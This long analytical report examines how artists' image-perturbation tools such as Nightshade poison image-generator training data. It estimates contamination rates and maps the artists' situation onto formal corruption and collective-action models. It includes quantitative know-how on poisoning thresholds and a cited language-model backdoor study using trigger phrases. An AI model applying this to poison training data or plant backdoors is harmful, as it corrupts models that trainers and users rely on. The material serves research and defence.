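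Social networks can train on pictures without scraping them. Januseva and Zarina (2025) report in *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training* that Instagram, X and Pinterest use their members' data to train their own AI. Pinterest does so by default, regardless of when the content was posted. These companies already hold the files, so robots.txt doesn't protect pictures from them. None of them has published a count of altered pictures.

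A picture altered with Nightshade should pass the usual automatic check that captions match their pictures, provided its caption is accurate. The effect of filters for attractiveness is harder to predict. LAION-Aesthetic, for example, keeps only about an eighth of the full LAION collection. Professional artwork might score higher than the average web picture, but a strong perturbation leaves visible marks that could lower its score.

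An artist who applies Nightshade to a painting of a car may post it with the words "finished this one at last!" If a trainer uses those words as the caption, the picture teaches the model nothing false about "car". No published study examines the captions that accompany pictures altered with Nightshade. Trainers who use software to write new captions would solve this problem for the artist, since the new caption would name the car, though the longer captions may weaken the poison in another way.

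### Why nobody has a count

No one appears to have counted the altered pictures in a public training set, which would be the simplest way to fill these gaps. LAION predates Glaze, so it contained none when its makers compiled it. *GLEAN* points out that altered pictures in newer collections are not labeled as altered. The company Spawning runs a website where artists can check whether a work has gone into training, but finding a work there does not show whether the copy was altered.

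Detection software could help only if it made extremely few mistakes. If one picture in 5,000 is altered, a detector that wrongly flags one clean picture in 1,000 will flag about five clean pictures for every altered one in the collection. A researcher could correct for this by measuring the error rate on pictures from before 2023, if those pictures resemble newer ones.

### A scenario for the overall contamination rate

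No count of altered pictures is available, so the table uses a range of assumed numbers, which are not estimates. It also assumes a collection of 5 billion pictures, the size of LAION.

| Altered pictures in the collection | Overall contamination rate | One altered picture in every |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.002% | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2% | 500 |

The first row would require, for example, 10,000 artists with ten altered pictures each in the collection, and the last would require 100,000 artists with 100 each. The Reddit user claimed to have taken close to ten million works from Cara, so the last row is roughly what would happen if an entire social network of artists altered its pictures and a trainer collected nearly all of them. That is possible, but there is no evidence of anything on that scale.

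Suppose 500,000 artists each post 20 altered pictures, for a total of 10 million. If trainers collect half of them and half of those pass the filters, 2.5 million enter the collection, a contamination rate of 0.05%. If half of these still carry a working perturbation, and half of those have captions that name the right concept, only 625,000 would work as poison. Each "half" is a guess, and the true shares could be much higher or lower.

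Even 0.2% is far below the rates in most poisoning research. The Nightshade paper cites earlier work in which attacks on image classifiers needed to corrupt at least 5% of the training data to plant a hidden trigger, and 20% to cause errors in general. Ding and colleagues needed at least 8% to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 collapse. At 0.2%, an update on 100,000 pairs would contain about 200 altered pictures, spread across the subjects that artists draw. Artists are therefore unlikely to make a whole base model collapse, but they could still damage a single concept, because that depends on the share of that concept's pictures that are altered.

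The 0.2% ceiling applies only to this scenario. If all 10 million altered pictures ended up in a set of 600 million, the size of LAION-Aesthetic, they would make up about 1.7% of it. The share could be higher still in a collection built mainly from art sites.

### How users differ

The altered pictures vary because artists choose different programs and settings. Some use only Glaze, some use only Nightshade, and many use both, though not necessarily in the order the university advises, which is Nightshade first. In the week after Nightshade's release, VentureBeat reported the opposite order, so artists who followed its report would have produced a different kind of picture.

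Artists also choose the strength of the perturbation. Glaze offers low, default and high settings, and the high setting leaves marks that are easy to see. An illustrator who works in flat colours has more reason to choose a low setting than a painter with heavy brushwork. Januseva and Zarina compared seven sets of illustrations altered with different settings of Glaze, Nightshade and Mist, and artists can produce all of these variants. Nobody has published data on which settings artists choose.

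Versions of the tools also differ. The team changed Glaze in version 2.1 to resist a new attack, but pictures that artists had already posted kept the older perturbation. Nightshade has changed less. Its version 1.0.2, from April 2024, fixed a bug on Macs.

The choice of subjects is also uneven. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 163 of the 203 respondents did illustration and 99 designed characters or creatures. If Nightshade's users resemble them, shaded pictures will show many more fantasy creatures than household appliances. The number of pictures per user probably varies widely too, since some artists post daily and others a few times a year. A company with a large archive could contribute more pictures than thousands of individuals. Zhao told AFP in 2023 that several companies had asked about using Nightshade, but none seems to have announced doing so.

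### Has any deployed model suffered?

There is no publicly known case of pictures altered by artists damaging a deployed image generator. In January 2024 Zhao told VentureBeat that his team had not heard from the companies behind the main generators and did not expect to. No model trainer appears to have published how many altered pictures it found, or blamed a fault in a model on them.

The tools have become part of a broader protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement to feed false or corrupted material to future models. An essay that SoylentNews reposted in April 2026 compares data poisoning with civil disobedience and mentions methods that need no special software, such as false websites and joke posts on Reddit. It also warns that people who poison data might face charges under American or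 British computer misuse laws. Much of this material is text, so it doesn't add to the number of altered pictures, and it is made without the shared software that makes Nightshade's users unusual.

The trainers' silence is weak evidence either way, because a company that found poison could remove it, or return to an earlier copy of its model, without telling anyone. But if a common concept were severely damaged, millions of users would notice that the generator drew cats when they asked for dogs. Generators released since Nightshade have shown no such general failure. The University of Cambridge notes that the generator OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 could imitate Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and set off a viral craze. Far fewer people would notice if a model became slightly worse at drawing griffins, and outsiders could not trace the decline to altered pictures without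 seeing the training data.

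## Which formal model of corrupted data fits these artists?

A corruption model specifies which training examples a corrupter may change, how, and with what knowledge. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many such models since the 1960s. The best fit among the standard ones is total-variation contamination, which limits only how much of the data may differ from clean data. It covers everything Nightshade's users do, but also much that they cannot do. It is of little use here unless it is applied to one concept at a time, because a negligible share of the whole collection can be a large share of the pictures of one concept, such as griffins.

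### Random label noise and malicious noise

Most of the theory concerns classification, a simpler task than generating images. A learner receives examples with labels, such as photographs marked "dog" or "not dog", and looks for a rule that labels new examples correctly. The clean examples are random draws from a distribution *P*.

The mildest model comes from Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Each example *x* arrives intact, but its label may be wrong:

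label = the true label of *x* with probability 1 − η, the opposite label with probability η

The mistakes are independent of each other, and η is below one half. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong about a share *d* of examples. It will disagree with the noisy labels at the rate

*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η)

The true rule has *d* = 0, so it disagrees least often. A learner choosing among *N* candidate rules can therefore pick the one with the fewest disagreements. To keep its error below ε, with a chance of failure no greater than *q*, it is enough to have

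*m* = 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) · ln(2*N*/*q*)

examples. At 20% noise, this formula requires about 2.8 times as many examples as it does at zero noise. More data can make up for random mistakes, even frequent ones.

Angluin and Laird pointed out that their model leaves out cases in which the example itself changes into a different one. The model therefore doesn't cover Nightshade, which changes the picture but not the caption.

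Leslie Valiant introduced a harsher model, malicious noise, in 1985, and Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* analyzed the limits of learning under it. The learner receives a clean example with probability 1 − η, and with probability η an adversary supplies an example and label of its choice. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution *P* and the learner's current state, and has unlimited computing power.

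More data does not help here. Kearns and Li showed that, for nearly any learning problem, no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless

η < ε / (1 + ε)

Suppose two possible rules differ only on a small group of examples, which makes up a share ε of the clean data. The adversary controls a share η of the examples the learner sees and uses all of them to show members of this group with the wrong label. The learner then sees correct labels for the group at the rate (1 − η)ε and wrong ones at the rate η. These rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε), so the data look the same whichever rule is true. A learner that aims for 5% error (ε = 0.05) can therefore tolerate at most 4.8% malicious noise.

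Solving the same formula for the error gives a minimum of η/(1 − η) for a learner that must use one fixed rule. Blanc (2026) showed in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a learner whose rule may make random choices can halve this to ½ · η/(1 − η), and that no learner can do better. The minimum still grows with the noise rate.

### Huber contamination, total variation and nasty noise

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the simplest model of contaminated data in 1964. The learner's data come from a mixture *Q* of the clean distribution *P* and an arbitrary distribution *R*:

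*Q* = (1 − η)*P* + η*R*

The contamination reduces the frequency of all clean examples by the same proportion. For any set *A* of possible examples, *Q*(*A*) is at least (1 − η)*P*(*A*), so no kind of clean example loses more than a fraction η of its original frequency. Malicious noise is a version of this model in which the adversary can react to what the learner has already seen.

Total-variation contamination drops the requirement of even thinning. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set, and the model only requires that

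TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| ≤ η

Any Huber contamination at rate η satisfies this condition, but so do some changes that remove one kind of picture disproportionately. Suppose griffins appear in 0.05% of pictures. Total-variation contamination at a rate of 0.05% could replace all of those pictures, whereas Huber contamination at the same rate would leave 99.95% of them in place.

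Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise, a version in which the adversary sees the data first. The learner draws *m* clean examples as usual. The adversary inspects all of them, chooses which to replace, and puts anything in their place. The number of replacements follows a binomial distribution with an average of η*m*. The minimum error is 2η for a fixed rule. Blanc's random rules reduce it to 1.5η, or to η if the learner is designed for one known distribution. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially a lower limit on the error in both adversarial models.

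### Poison with correct labels and poison aimed at one group

Nightshade's captions are true, so theories of clean-label poisoning might seem the natural place to look. In Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, the attacker may add examples to a training set *S* but has to label them correctly. The attacker knows *S* and wants the learner to get one particular test example *x* wrong. That example is "attackable" if some set of correctly labelled additions achieves this:

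learner(*S* + additions)(*x*) ≠ true label of *x*

Correctly labeled examples can't raise the overall error much for a learner whose rule fits all its data, but they can cause particular mistakes, depending on how the learner fills the gaps between examples. Blum and colleagues give the example of a learner that must find an interval of positive points on a line when every true label is negative. If the learner always guesses that the widest gap between negative examples is positive, an attacker can add true negative examples to the other gaps until the one containing the target point *x* is the widest. A learner that prefers the smallest interval consistent with the data can't be tricked this way. If the attacker can add at most *t* examples, the number of training examples needed for protection grows roughly in proportion to *t*.

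Blum and colleagues also describe work by Saeed Mahloujifar, Mohammad Mahmoody and others on "*p*-tampering". Each training example has an independent probability *p* of being open to tampering, and the attacker can replace any such example with another correctly labelled one. This is closer to what artists do, since it replaces examples instead of adding them. In a stronger version, the attacker picks which examples to replace. The attacker can then turn a small chance of failure on one test example into near certainty by replacing on the order of √*m* of the *m* training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100,000 examples, √*m* is about 316.

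Subpopulation poisoning is about the target rather than the method. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, define it with a filter function *F*, which equals 1 for examples in the group under attack and 0 for all others. The attacker wants a high value of the first quantity below and a low value of the second:

target damage = average of (error with poison − error without), where *F*(*x*) = 1

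collateral damage = average of (error with poison − error without), where *F*(*x*) = 0

The attacker doesn't know the training set, but has similar data and can only add examples. Jagielski and colleagues set the amount of poison relative to the size of the targeted group, not the whole dataset. In one experiment, they added 126 pictures to a training set of 25,000, or about 0.5%. The model then misclassified 74% of one small group, while its accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same.

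These definitions suit Nightshade's aim. For a poison against "dog", *F* selects dog prompts, and the Nightshade tests showed high target damage and little damage to distant concepts. The definitions fit less well for related words such as "wolf", because the damage to them falls partly outside the group the attacker chose. *Fragile Giants* (2024) also changes the mechanism, defining a subpopulation attack as one that transforms existing pairs of examples and labels. The artists' programs do something similar, although the paper's attack flips labels.

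### The artists' case in symbols

Let *P* be the distribution of pairs of a picture *x* and a caption *t* that a trainer would have collected if no artist had altered anything. An artist alters a given pair with probability π(*x*, *t*), which may depend on anything about the pair, such as its subject or style. The corruption rule *K* then gives the distribution of the altered pair, which has a new picture and the same caption. *K* can be random, so it can include an artist's choice of program, version and strength, as well as the recompression that a website applies to the altered file.

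The trainer's data follow a distribution *Q*. For any set *A* of pairs,

*Q*(*A*) = E[ (1 − π(*x*, *t*)) · **1**{(*x*, *t*) in *A*} + π(*x*, *t*) · *K*(*A* | *x*, *t*) ]

E is the average over clean pairs, and **1**{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is for pairs that stay clean, and the second for pairs that go through a tool. Since *P*(*A*) is just the average of **1**{(*x*, *t*) in *A*}, subtracting it leaves

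*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) = E[ π(*x*, *t*) · ( *K*(*A* | *x*, *t*) − **1**{(*x*, *t*) in *A*} ) ]

The difference in the inner parentheses always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between −E[π] and E[π]. This holds for every set *A*, and therefore

TV(*P*, *Q*) ≤ E[π]

The contamination rate, E[π], is the expected share of altered pictures in the collection. So if artists alter 0.05% of a trainer's pictures, the total-variation contamination rate is at most 0.05%, whatever tool they use and whichever pictures they choose.

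If altered pictures contain pixel patterns that practically never occur in clean ones, the distance is almost exactly E[π]. The set of all altered pictures then has probability near zero under *P* and E[π] under *Q*. Resizing the pictures or passing them through an encoder cannot increase the distance, provided the trainer treats altered and clean pictures alike.

Now suppose that artists alter every kind of picture equally often, so π is a constant η. The formula becomes

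*Q* = (1 − η)*P* + η*R*

where *R* is the distribution that would result if the tools processed every picture. This is Huber contamination at rate η.

Huber contamination usually doesn't fit when artists alter some kinds of picture more often than others. Suppose that dogs make up 0.1% of the pictures, and artists alter half of the dogs and nothing else. The contamination rate is then 0.05%. Huber contamination at that rate would leave at least 99.95% of the clean dog pictures in place, but only 50% remain. The Huber rate would have to be 50%, the highest value of π for any kind of picture. If a single artist with a recognisable style alters everything she posts, π equals 1 for her pictures and no Huber rate below 100% fits. The exception would be a tool whose output could pass for clean dog pictures and so replace the missing ones, but Nightshade does not work that way.

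Looking at one concept at a time partly solves this. The tools leave captions alone, so they do not move pictures from one concept to another. The concept contamination rate for "dog" is the average of π over pairs about dogs, and the dog data lie within that total-variation distance of clean dog data. The dog data also fit Huber's model if artists alter all kinds of dog pictures equally often. They probably don't, since far more illustrators than pet owners use the tools, so a model might keep generating good photographs of dogs but fail at watercolours of them.

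The formula describes a single pair drawn at random. Since an artist may alter her whole portfolio or none of it, pictures by the same person are not independent. Two trainers who collect from different sites could therefore get quite different shares of altered pictures.

### Comparing the models on four properties

The table shows how the artists compare with each model. "Chance" means that the corrupter does not choose which examples to corrupt.

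| Model | Adds or replaces examples | Which examples are affected | Allowed change | Label or caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Replaces labels | Chance | None to the example | Flipped |
| Malicious noise | Replaces | Chance | Anything | Free |
| Huber contamination | Replaces or adds | Chance | Anything | Free |
| Total variation | Replaces or adds | Any | Anything | Free |
| Nasty noise | Replaces | Adversary's choice, after seeing the sample | Anything | Free |
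| Clean-label (Blum and colleagues) | Adds | None of the clean ones | Any correctly labelled example | Must be correct |
| *p*-tampering | Replaces | Chance | Any correctly labelled example | Must be correct |
| Subpopulation (Jagielski and colleagues) | Adds | None of the clean ones | Any valid example | Free |
| Artists using Nightshade | Mostly replaces | Their own pictures | Small visible change | Unchanged |

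In the Nightshade paper, the attacker adds poisoned pictures to an otherwise clean training set. But an artist usually alters a picture she would have posted anyway, replacing a clean picture with a poisoned one. If a trainer has 100 clean dog pictures, adding 50 poisoned ones makes one third of the dog pictures poisoned, while altering 50 of the originals makes it half. The difference is negligible when only a small share of the pictures is poisoned. Replacement also leaves the number of "dog" captions unchanged, so a trainer watching for a sudden rise in that number would not see one.

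Some artists do add pictures. In the surveys, many said they expected to post less because of AI, and an artist who posts a painting only because she can shade it first adds a picture to the collection. She also adds one if she posts a shaded version while an older clean copy remains online. The total-variation bound still holds in these cases if one counts every altered picture in the final collection.

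An artist can alter only her own work, and artists as a group favour certain subjects, so the altered pictures are neither random nor chosen by one adversary. The *p*-tampering model would otherwise be a good match, but its single probability *p* for all pictures rules it out. Nasty noise allows for the uneven choice of subjects, but in that model the adversary sees the whole sample, which no artist does.

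Most models in the table leave out the limit on visible change. Total-variation distance ignores how much an image changes, so altering one pixel counts the same as replacing a picture of a dog with one of a cake. This makes the model very pessimistic about small changes in general. It is less misleading for Nightshade, because a small change in pixels becomes a large change in the encoder's representation.

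In the generator's coordinates, a shaded picture of a dog with its caption fixed is also much closer to a falsely labelled example than to a correct one. In their clean-label theory, Blum and colleagues show that correct additions can't raise the overall error much, but they assume that some rule fits every example, including the poison. No sensible rule fits both the clean dogs and the shaded ones in these coordinates, so that limit on the error does not carry over.

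### From counts to rates

The proportion of poisoned pictures depends on whether they are compared with the whole dataset or only with the pictures related to one concept. Of the 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, 0.047%, or 282,000, are related to the word "fantasy" and its near neighbours. The Nightshade paper reports that an attack succeeds, on average, when the poison equals 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. For "fantasy" that would be 5,640 pictures, less than 0.001% of the whole dataset. The table repeats the calculation for other words in the paper's list.

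| Concept | Share of the set, with related words | Pictures | 2% of those | Same number as a share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 393,600 | 0.066% |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 | 0.0021% |
| Fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,640 | 0.0009% |
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 | 0.0002% |

If the 2% figure held at this scale, 564 artists with ten suitable fantasy pictures each could supply enough poison for "fantasy", provided the trainer collected all the pictures. Poisoning "portrait" would take about seventy times as many artists.

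The tests on finished models involved a very different contamination rate. According to the paper, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the data, so an update on 100,000 pairs should contain about 100 clean dog pictures. Adding 100 poisons makes the concept contamination rate about 50%, while the rate for the whole update is only 0.1%. The paper's appendix gives the update size as 50,000 pairs, which would mean about 50 clean dog pictures and a concept contamination rate of two thirds.

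This makes the paper's best-known result, which took 100 poisoned pictures, harder for a few artists to reproduce than it sounds. Artists mostly replace pictures, and an update of this size has only about 100 dog pictures, so they would have to alter all of them to supply 100 poisons by replacement alone. They could come much closer to altering every picture of a rare subject drawn mostly by illustrators, such as griffins. In a larger update, 100 altered dog pictures would be a smaller share, but the single-concept tests did not show whether 100 would still be enough.

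The experiments on many concepts also used high poisoning rates. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each takes 25,000 poisoned pictures, which make up 20% of the mix when added to 100,000 clean pairs and one third when added to 50,000.

### Where the 2% comes from

The 2% figure comes from the small model that the Nightshade team trained from scratch. The average concept in that model had 2,260 clean pictures, so 2% is about 45 poisons. But 50 poisons gave success rates of only 70–80%, and the experiment behind the 2% figure required over 90%. With 200 poisons, or 8.8% of 2,260, the success rate was 96%. Judging from these counts, the threshold for an average concept should lie between 2% and 9%.

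The mismatch probably comes from how the team ran the experiment. To see how clean data affect the poison, they added clean LAION pictures of the concepts, and the number of poisons needed rose linearly. For example, 100 poisons would be 2% of 5,000 clean pictures but 4.4% of 2,260. An average that includes concepts with many added pictures could therefore be lower than the ratio for a typical concept before the additions.

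The 2% figure fits the finished models even less well. They had already trained on nearly one million clean pictures of each concept, 2% of which would be almost 20,000, yet 100 to 200 poisoned pictures were enough in an update. One hundred poisoned pictures equal 0.01% of all the pictures of the concept the model had ever seen, but 100% of the number of clean dog pictures in the update. The most recent training data seem to affect the model far more than older data, so no single percentage can describe both settings.

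There are other reasons not to apply 2% to a base model trained from scratch on 600 million pictures. The team measured the linear relationship on a model trained on about a million pictures, and it may not hold at larger sizes. Some concepts are also easier to poison than others. The paper found that the cruder poison with false captions worked better on art styles than on objects, and better on rare concepts than on common ones. In classification, *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found large differences between groups within a single dataset, even with the strongest attacks. The figure of 5,640 pictures for "fantasy" is therefore a worked example, and the true number could be many times higher or lower.

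### Does the fraction matter, or the number?

Every formal model in the table that has a rate η expresses the amount of poison as a fraction of the data. Recent work on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples can matter more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, as is normal. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

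The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

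The Nightshade paper instead reports a straight line, where more clean pictures required more poison, but its experiment added a different kind of clean data. The Nightshade team added clean pictures of the poisoned concept itself, which competed directly with the poison. Souly and colleagues used a trigger phrase that presumably never appeared in the clean text, so no clean document taught the model what should follow it. In the terms used here, the trigger's concept contamination rate was 100% at every size. Both results fit the idea behind concept sparsity, that poison competes mainly with clean data about the same thing. Neither team ran the experiment that would test this on image generators, which would fix the number of clean and shaded dog pictures and add more pictures of everything else.

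If this reading is right, the near-constant number applies to artists only for concepts that hardly anyone else supplies images of, such as the name of an invented character or a little-known illustrator. For "dog" or "car", the concept contamination rate is the better guide. The language-model result also covers only a narrow set of hidden triggers, whereas Nightshade has no trigger and targets ordinary words. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the triggers survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

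Artists also differ from a lone attacker because the amount of poison they contribute can grow with the training set. A lone attacker might plant a fixed number of documents, say 250, so the poison's share falls as the training set gets larger. If artists alter a steady share of the pictures they post, a trainer who collects twice as many pictures from the same kinds of sites gets about twice as many altered ones, so the poison is not diluted. If a fixed number of altered pictures is enough to poison a concept, collecting more would even make the attack easier.

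### What the theorems leave out for image generators

The limits for malicious and nasty noise concern the average error over all examples, which can hide the kind of damage Nightshade is designed to cause. If a model got every "fantasy" prompt wrong and everything else right, and users asked for fantasy as often as it appears in LAION-Aesthetic, its average error would be 0.047%, an excellent result by the standards of these theorems. Jagielski and colleagues' target damage would reveal this failure because it measures the error within the targeted group.

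The theorems also describe what the best possible learner can achieve, but trainers of image generators do not use one. In the model trained from scratch, 50 shaded pictures were only about 2% of the pictures of a concept but made most of the model's output for that concept wrong, because a few consistent pictures outweigh many varied ones. A corruption model describes only the data, so it cannot predict the size of this effect.

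Even the falsely captioned pictures did more damage than one would expect from random label noise. In the same model, 500 of them corrupted most of a concept's output, though they made up only 18% of its pictures. By Angluin and Laird's formula, a classifier would need only about 2.4 times as many examples at 18% random noise as at zero noise. The poison is not random, since every false caption for "dog" goes with a cat, but clean dogs still outnumbered the cats by more than four to one, so the data still contained the information needed to draw a dog.

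Errors are also hard to define for an image generator. A classifier is right or wrong about a photograph, but there are endless good pictures of a dog, and a picture of a dog with six legs is partly right. Theorems about Huber contamination mostly concern estimating a few quantities, such as an average, and they usually assume that the clean data follow a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, which captioned pictures from the web do not. The theorems for classifiers also don't explain why poisoning hundreds of concepts ruined the pictures of concepts that nobody had poisoned.

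Total-variation contamination allows everything the artists do and more, so a proof that a training method withstands it at a given concept contamination rate would also cover these artists. Impossibility results do not transfer in the same way. The Kearns-Li argument relies on an adversary who can present any example with any label, while an artist can only make faint changes to her own pictures. A trainer may therefore be able to do better against artists than the worst-case limits allow, especially if the trainer knows the corruption rule *K*.

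## Do independent artists using one tool act like a crowd or like a single attacker?

Artists who use Nightshade act like a crowd in deciding separately whether to alter a picture, but the software determines most of what the alteration does. Their combined effect may be closer to that of a single attacker if the program shifts every artist's pictures tagged "car", for example, toward the same target concept. Neither the user guide nor the Nightshade paper specifies whether it does.

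### The tag and the target

When an artist loads a picture, Nightshade suggests a one-word tag for its main subject, which she corrects if it is wrong. She also chooses how strong the perturbation should be and how long the program should search for a good one. The steps in the University of Chicago's user guide include no setting for the target concept, so the application presumably sets it.

According to the guide, the attack is strongest if Nightshade changes all images of a concept in the same way, for example by making every car look like a cow to the model. The guide doesn't explain how the program achieves this across thousands of computers. The program may contain a fixed list that pairs "car" with "cow", or it may pick a target at random for each user, in which case one artist's cars would look like cows to the model and another's would look like toasters.

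The developers' tests don't settle the question because all the poison against a given concept used the same target. According to the Nightshade paper, they drew that target at random from their list of objects or styles. The published success rates therefore reflect complete agreement on the target. Glaze chooses a target style at random for each user, which makes sense for a tool that protects one artist's name at a time, but it means that glazed pictures by different artists aren't shifted toward a common style.

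Anyone with several computers could test whether Nightshade gives independent users the same target. They would run it on each computer, using the same car photograph and the tag "car", then check where Stable Diffusion's public encoder places the results. If all the copies had moved toward the same concept, such as cows, the users would share a target.

### Aligned and scattered pushes

Simple geometry gives an idea of how much poison gains from pushing the model in a consistent direction. Treat the push from each poisoned picture as an arrow *v* of length 1. The total of *n* arrows then has the squared length

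|*v*₁ + … + *vₙ*|² = *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*

where *c* is the average cosine of the angle between two different arrows. If they all point the same way, *c* is 1 and the total length is *n*. If they point in random directions, *c* is close to 0 and the length is about √*n*. So 100 aligned pushes add up to 100, but 100 random ones add up to only about 10.

Suppose 100 artists each alter one picture of a car, and each alteration pushes a distance of 1 away from cars and 1 toward a target. Assume that the directions toward different targets are at right angles to each other. If everyone shares the target "cow", the pushes toward it add up to 100. If there are 50 targets with two artists each, the pushes toward the targets combine to √(50 × 2²), or about 14, and the push toward cows is only 2. But the pushes away from cars add up to 100 in both cases.

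Scattered targets therefore make it much harder to teach the model that a car is a cow, but they still make it less likely to draw a car when prompted for one. That might be enough for artists, who want the model to fail and don't need it to produce a particular wrong image. It would also count as success under the Nightshade paper's main measure, which only requires CLIP to assign the generated picture to a concept other than the prompted one.

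In practice, poison scattered across many targets would probably need many more pictures. The paper's falsely captioned pictures shared one target per concept but varied in composition and wording, and an attacker needed several times as many of them as shaded pictures to reach the same success rate. The two kinds of poison differ in other ways too, but if variation within one target raises the number of pictures needed this much, using 50 targets should raise it further.

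### The theory of algorithmic collective action

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied a group of people who agree to change the data they give to a company. A fraction α of the population joins the group, and every member applies the same strategy. The company then trains on the mixture

*P* = α*P*\* + (1 − α)*P*₀

where *P*₀ is the distribution of ordinary data and *P*\* is the distribution of the members' data after the change.

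Their main example is a platform that sorts freelancers' résumés by skill. Members insert an unusual symbol into their résumés and change the label to, say, "software developer". They succeed if the trained classifier gives that label to any résumé containing the symbol. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the guaranteed minimum success rate as

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · *P*₀(*X*\*) · ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)

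The terms are as follows:

- (1 − α)/α is the number of non-members for each member.
- *X*\* is the set of inputs that carry the signal, here the symbol, and *P*₀(*X*\*) is how often it appears in ordinary data.
- Δ is the largest gap, for any input with the signal, between the probability of the most likely label in ordinary data and that of the group's target label. It is at most 1.
- ε is how far the classifier may be from the best possible one, measured as the total-variation distance between the real training data and data for which it would be optimal.

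Hardt and colleagues corrected their treatment of ε in a revision of August 2024. The examples below use ε = 0.

A small group is guaranteed success only if its symbol is rare in ordinary résumés. Suppose that 0.01% of ordinary résumés contain the symbol, and that Δ is 1. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population is then guaranteed a success rate of at least 1 − 999 × 0.0001, or about 90%. A group that makes up 0.5% is guaranteed about 98%. But if 1% of ordinary résumés contain the symbol, the bound for the 0.5% group falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

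Experiments supported this. Hardt and colleagues trained a language model on 25,000 real résumés and controlled its output by changing fewer than 125 of them, or 0.5%. When they changed only the text and left the labels alone, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés in the target class to get that class among the predicted skills. Even then, they could not reliably make it the top prediction.

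### How well the theory fits artists

In an image generator, the caption is the input and the picture's coordinates are the output. An artist using Nightshade changes the output but leaves the input alone, and her signal is an ordinary word such as "car". If we consider only pictures captioned "car", all of them carry the signal, so *P*₀(*X*\*) is 1. The clean ones link the word firmly to cars, so Δ is also close to 1. The bound becomes

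*S*(α) ≥ 1 − (1 − α)/α

where α is now the concept contamination rate. This guarantees nothing unless artists alter more than half of the car pictures. At 60% the guaranteed success rate is 33%, and at 90% it is 89%.

Nightshade did far better than this against the model trained from scratch. It spoiled most of the model's images of a concept, even though clean pictures greatly outnumbered shaded ones. These results don't contradict the theorem, which gives a minimum for nearly optimal classifiers, but the theorem is a poor guide to how many artists an attack needs.

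Artists fit the theory in that many of them apply one strategy to their own data, and their success depends on their share of the relevant data. But the theory assumes that members are a random sample of the population, and artists are not, since illustrators make more images of dragons than the average person does. Artists also have no organiser who pools their data and gives instructions, apart from the software and its guide.

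Artists using Nightshade also get no feedback, since they post a picture once and never see the model during training. In one of the strategies that Hardt and colleagues analyse, by contrast, the group sees the company's model after every training step and chooses new data to steer the next one.

Hardt and colleagues also consider why anyone would join. Suppose that membership costs *c*, and that people who stay out still get a share γ of the benefit. Joining then pays only if

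*S*(α) > *c*/(1 − γ)

With a cost of 0.05, measured in the same units as success, and γ = 0.9, joining makes sense only if the group succeeds more than half the time. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 5, which is impossible because *S* cannot exceed 1. Nightshade is close to the second case, since an artist who never runs it would benefit almost as much as one who does if trainers started buying licences. It is popular anyway, so artists probably have other reasons to use it, such as protest or the hope that trainers will discard their shaded pictures.

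### Several groups and imperfect coordination

Karan and colleagues extended the bound to two groups. With ε = 0, the second group reduces the first group's guaranteed success rate by

(α₂/α₁) · *P*₂(*X*₁) · Δ₁₂

where α₁ and α₂ are the sizes of the groups, *P*₂(*X*₁) is how often the second group's data contain the first group's signal, and Δ₁₂ is how strongly those data favour a different target. If half the artists who alter cars aim at cows and half aim at toasters, all three factors equal 1, and neither group has any guarantee left. Karan and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the same outcome, in which two groups used one signal for different targets and both did much worse.

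The same formula covers a single group whose members make mistakes. Karan and colleagues tested this on résumés, with instructions to place a certain character every 20 words. When some members used the wrong character or put it in the wrong places, it did little harm once the group was large enough. Wrong labels were more damaging. When half the members of a group of 0.5% got both the character and the label wrong, the group's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 60%.

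A wrong label is the closest match to an artist with a different target, because both change the output that the model learns. One comparison suggests that such members undo some of the others' work. A group that supplied 0.25% of the 20,000 training résumés, with errors in 10% of them, outperformed a group that supplied 0.5% with errors in 40%. The larger group had more correct résumés, about 60 compared with about 45, so its extra errors must have counteracted some of them. The test used a small text classifier, and an image generator may respond differently.

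*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) allows for any number of groups. Its bound includes a penalty for groups that use the same signal for a different target. Groups with the same target add no penalty, but they don't strengthen the guarantee either.

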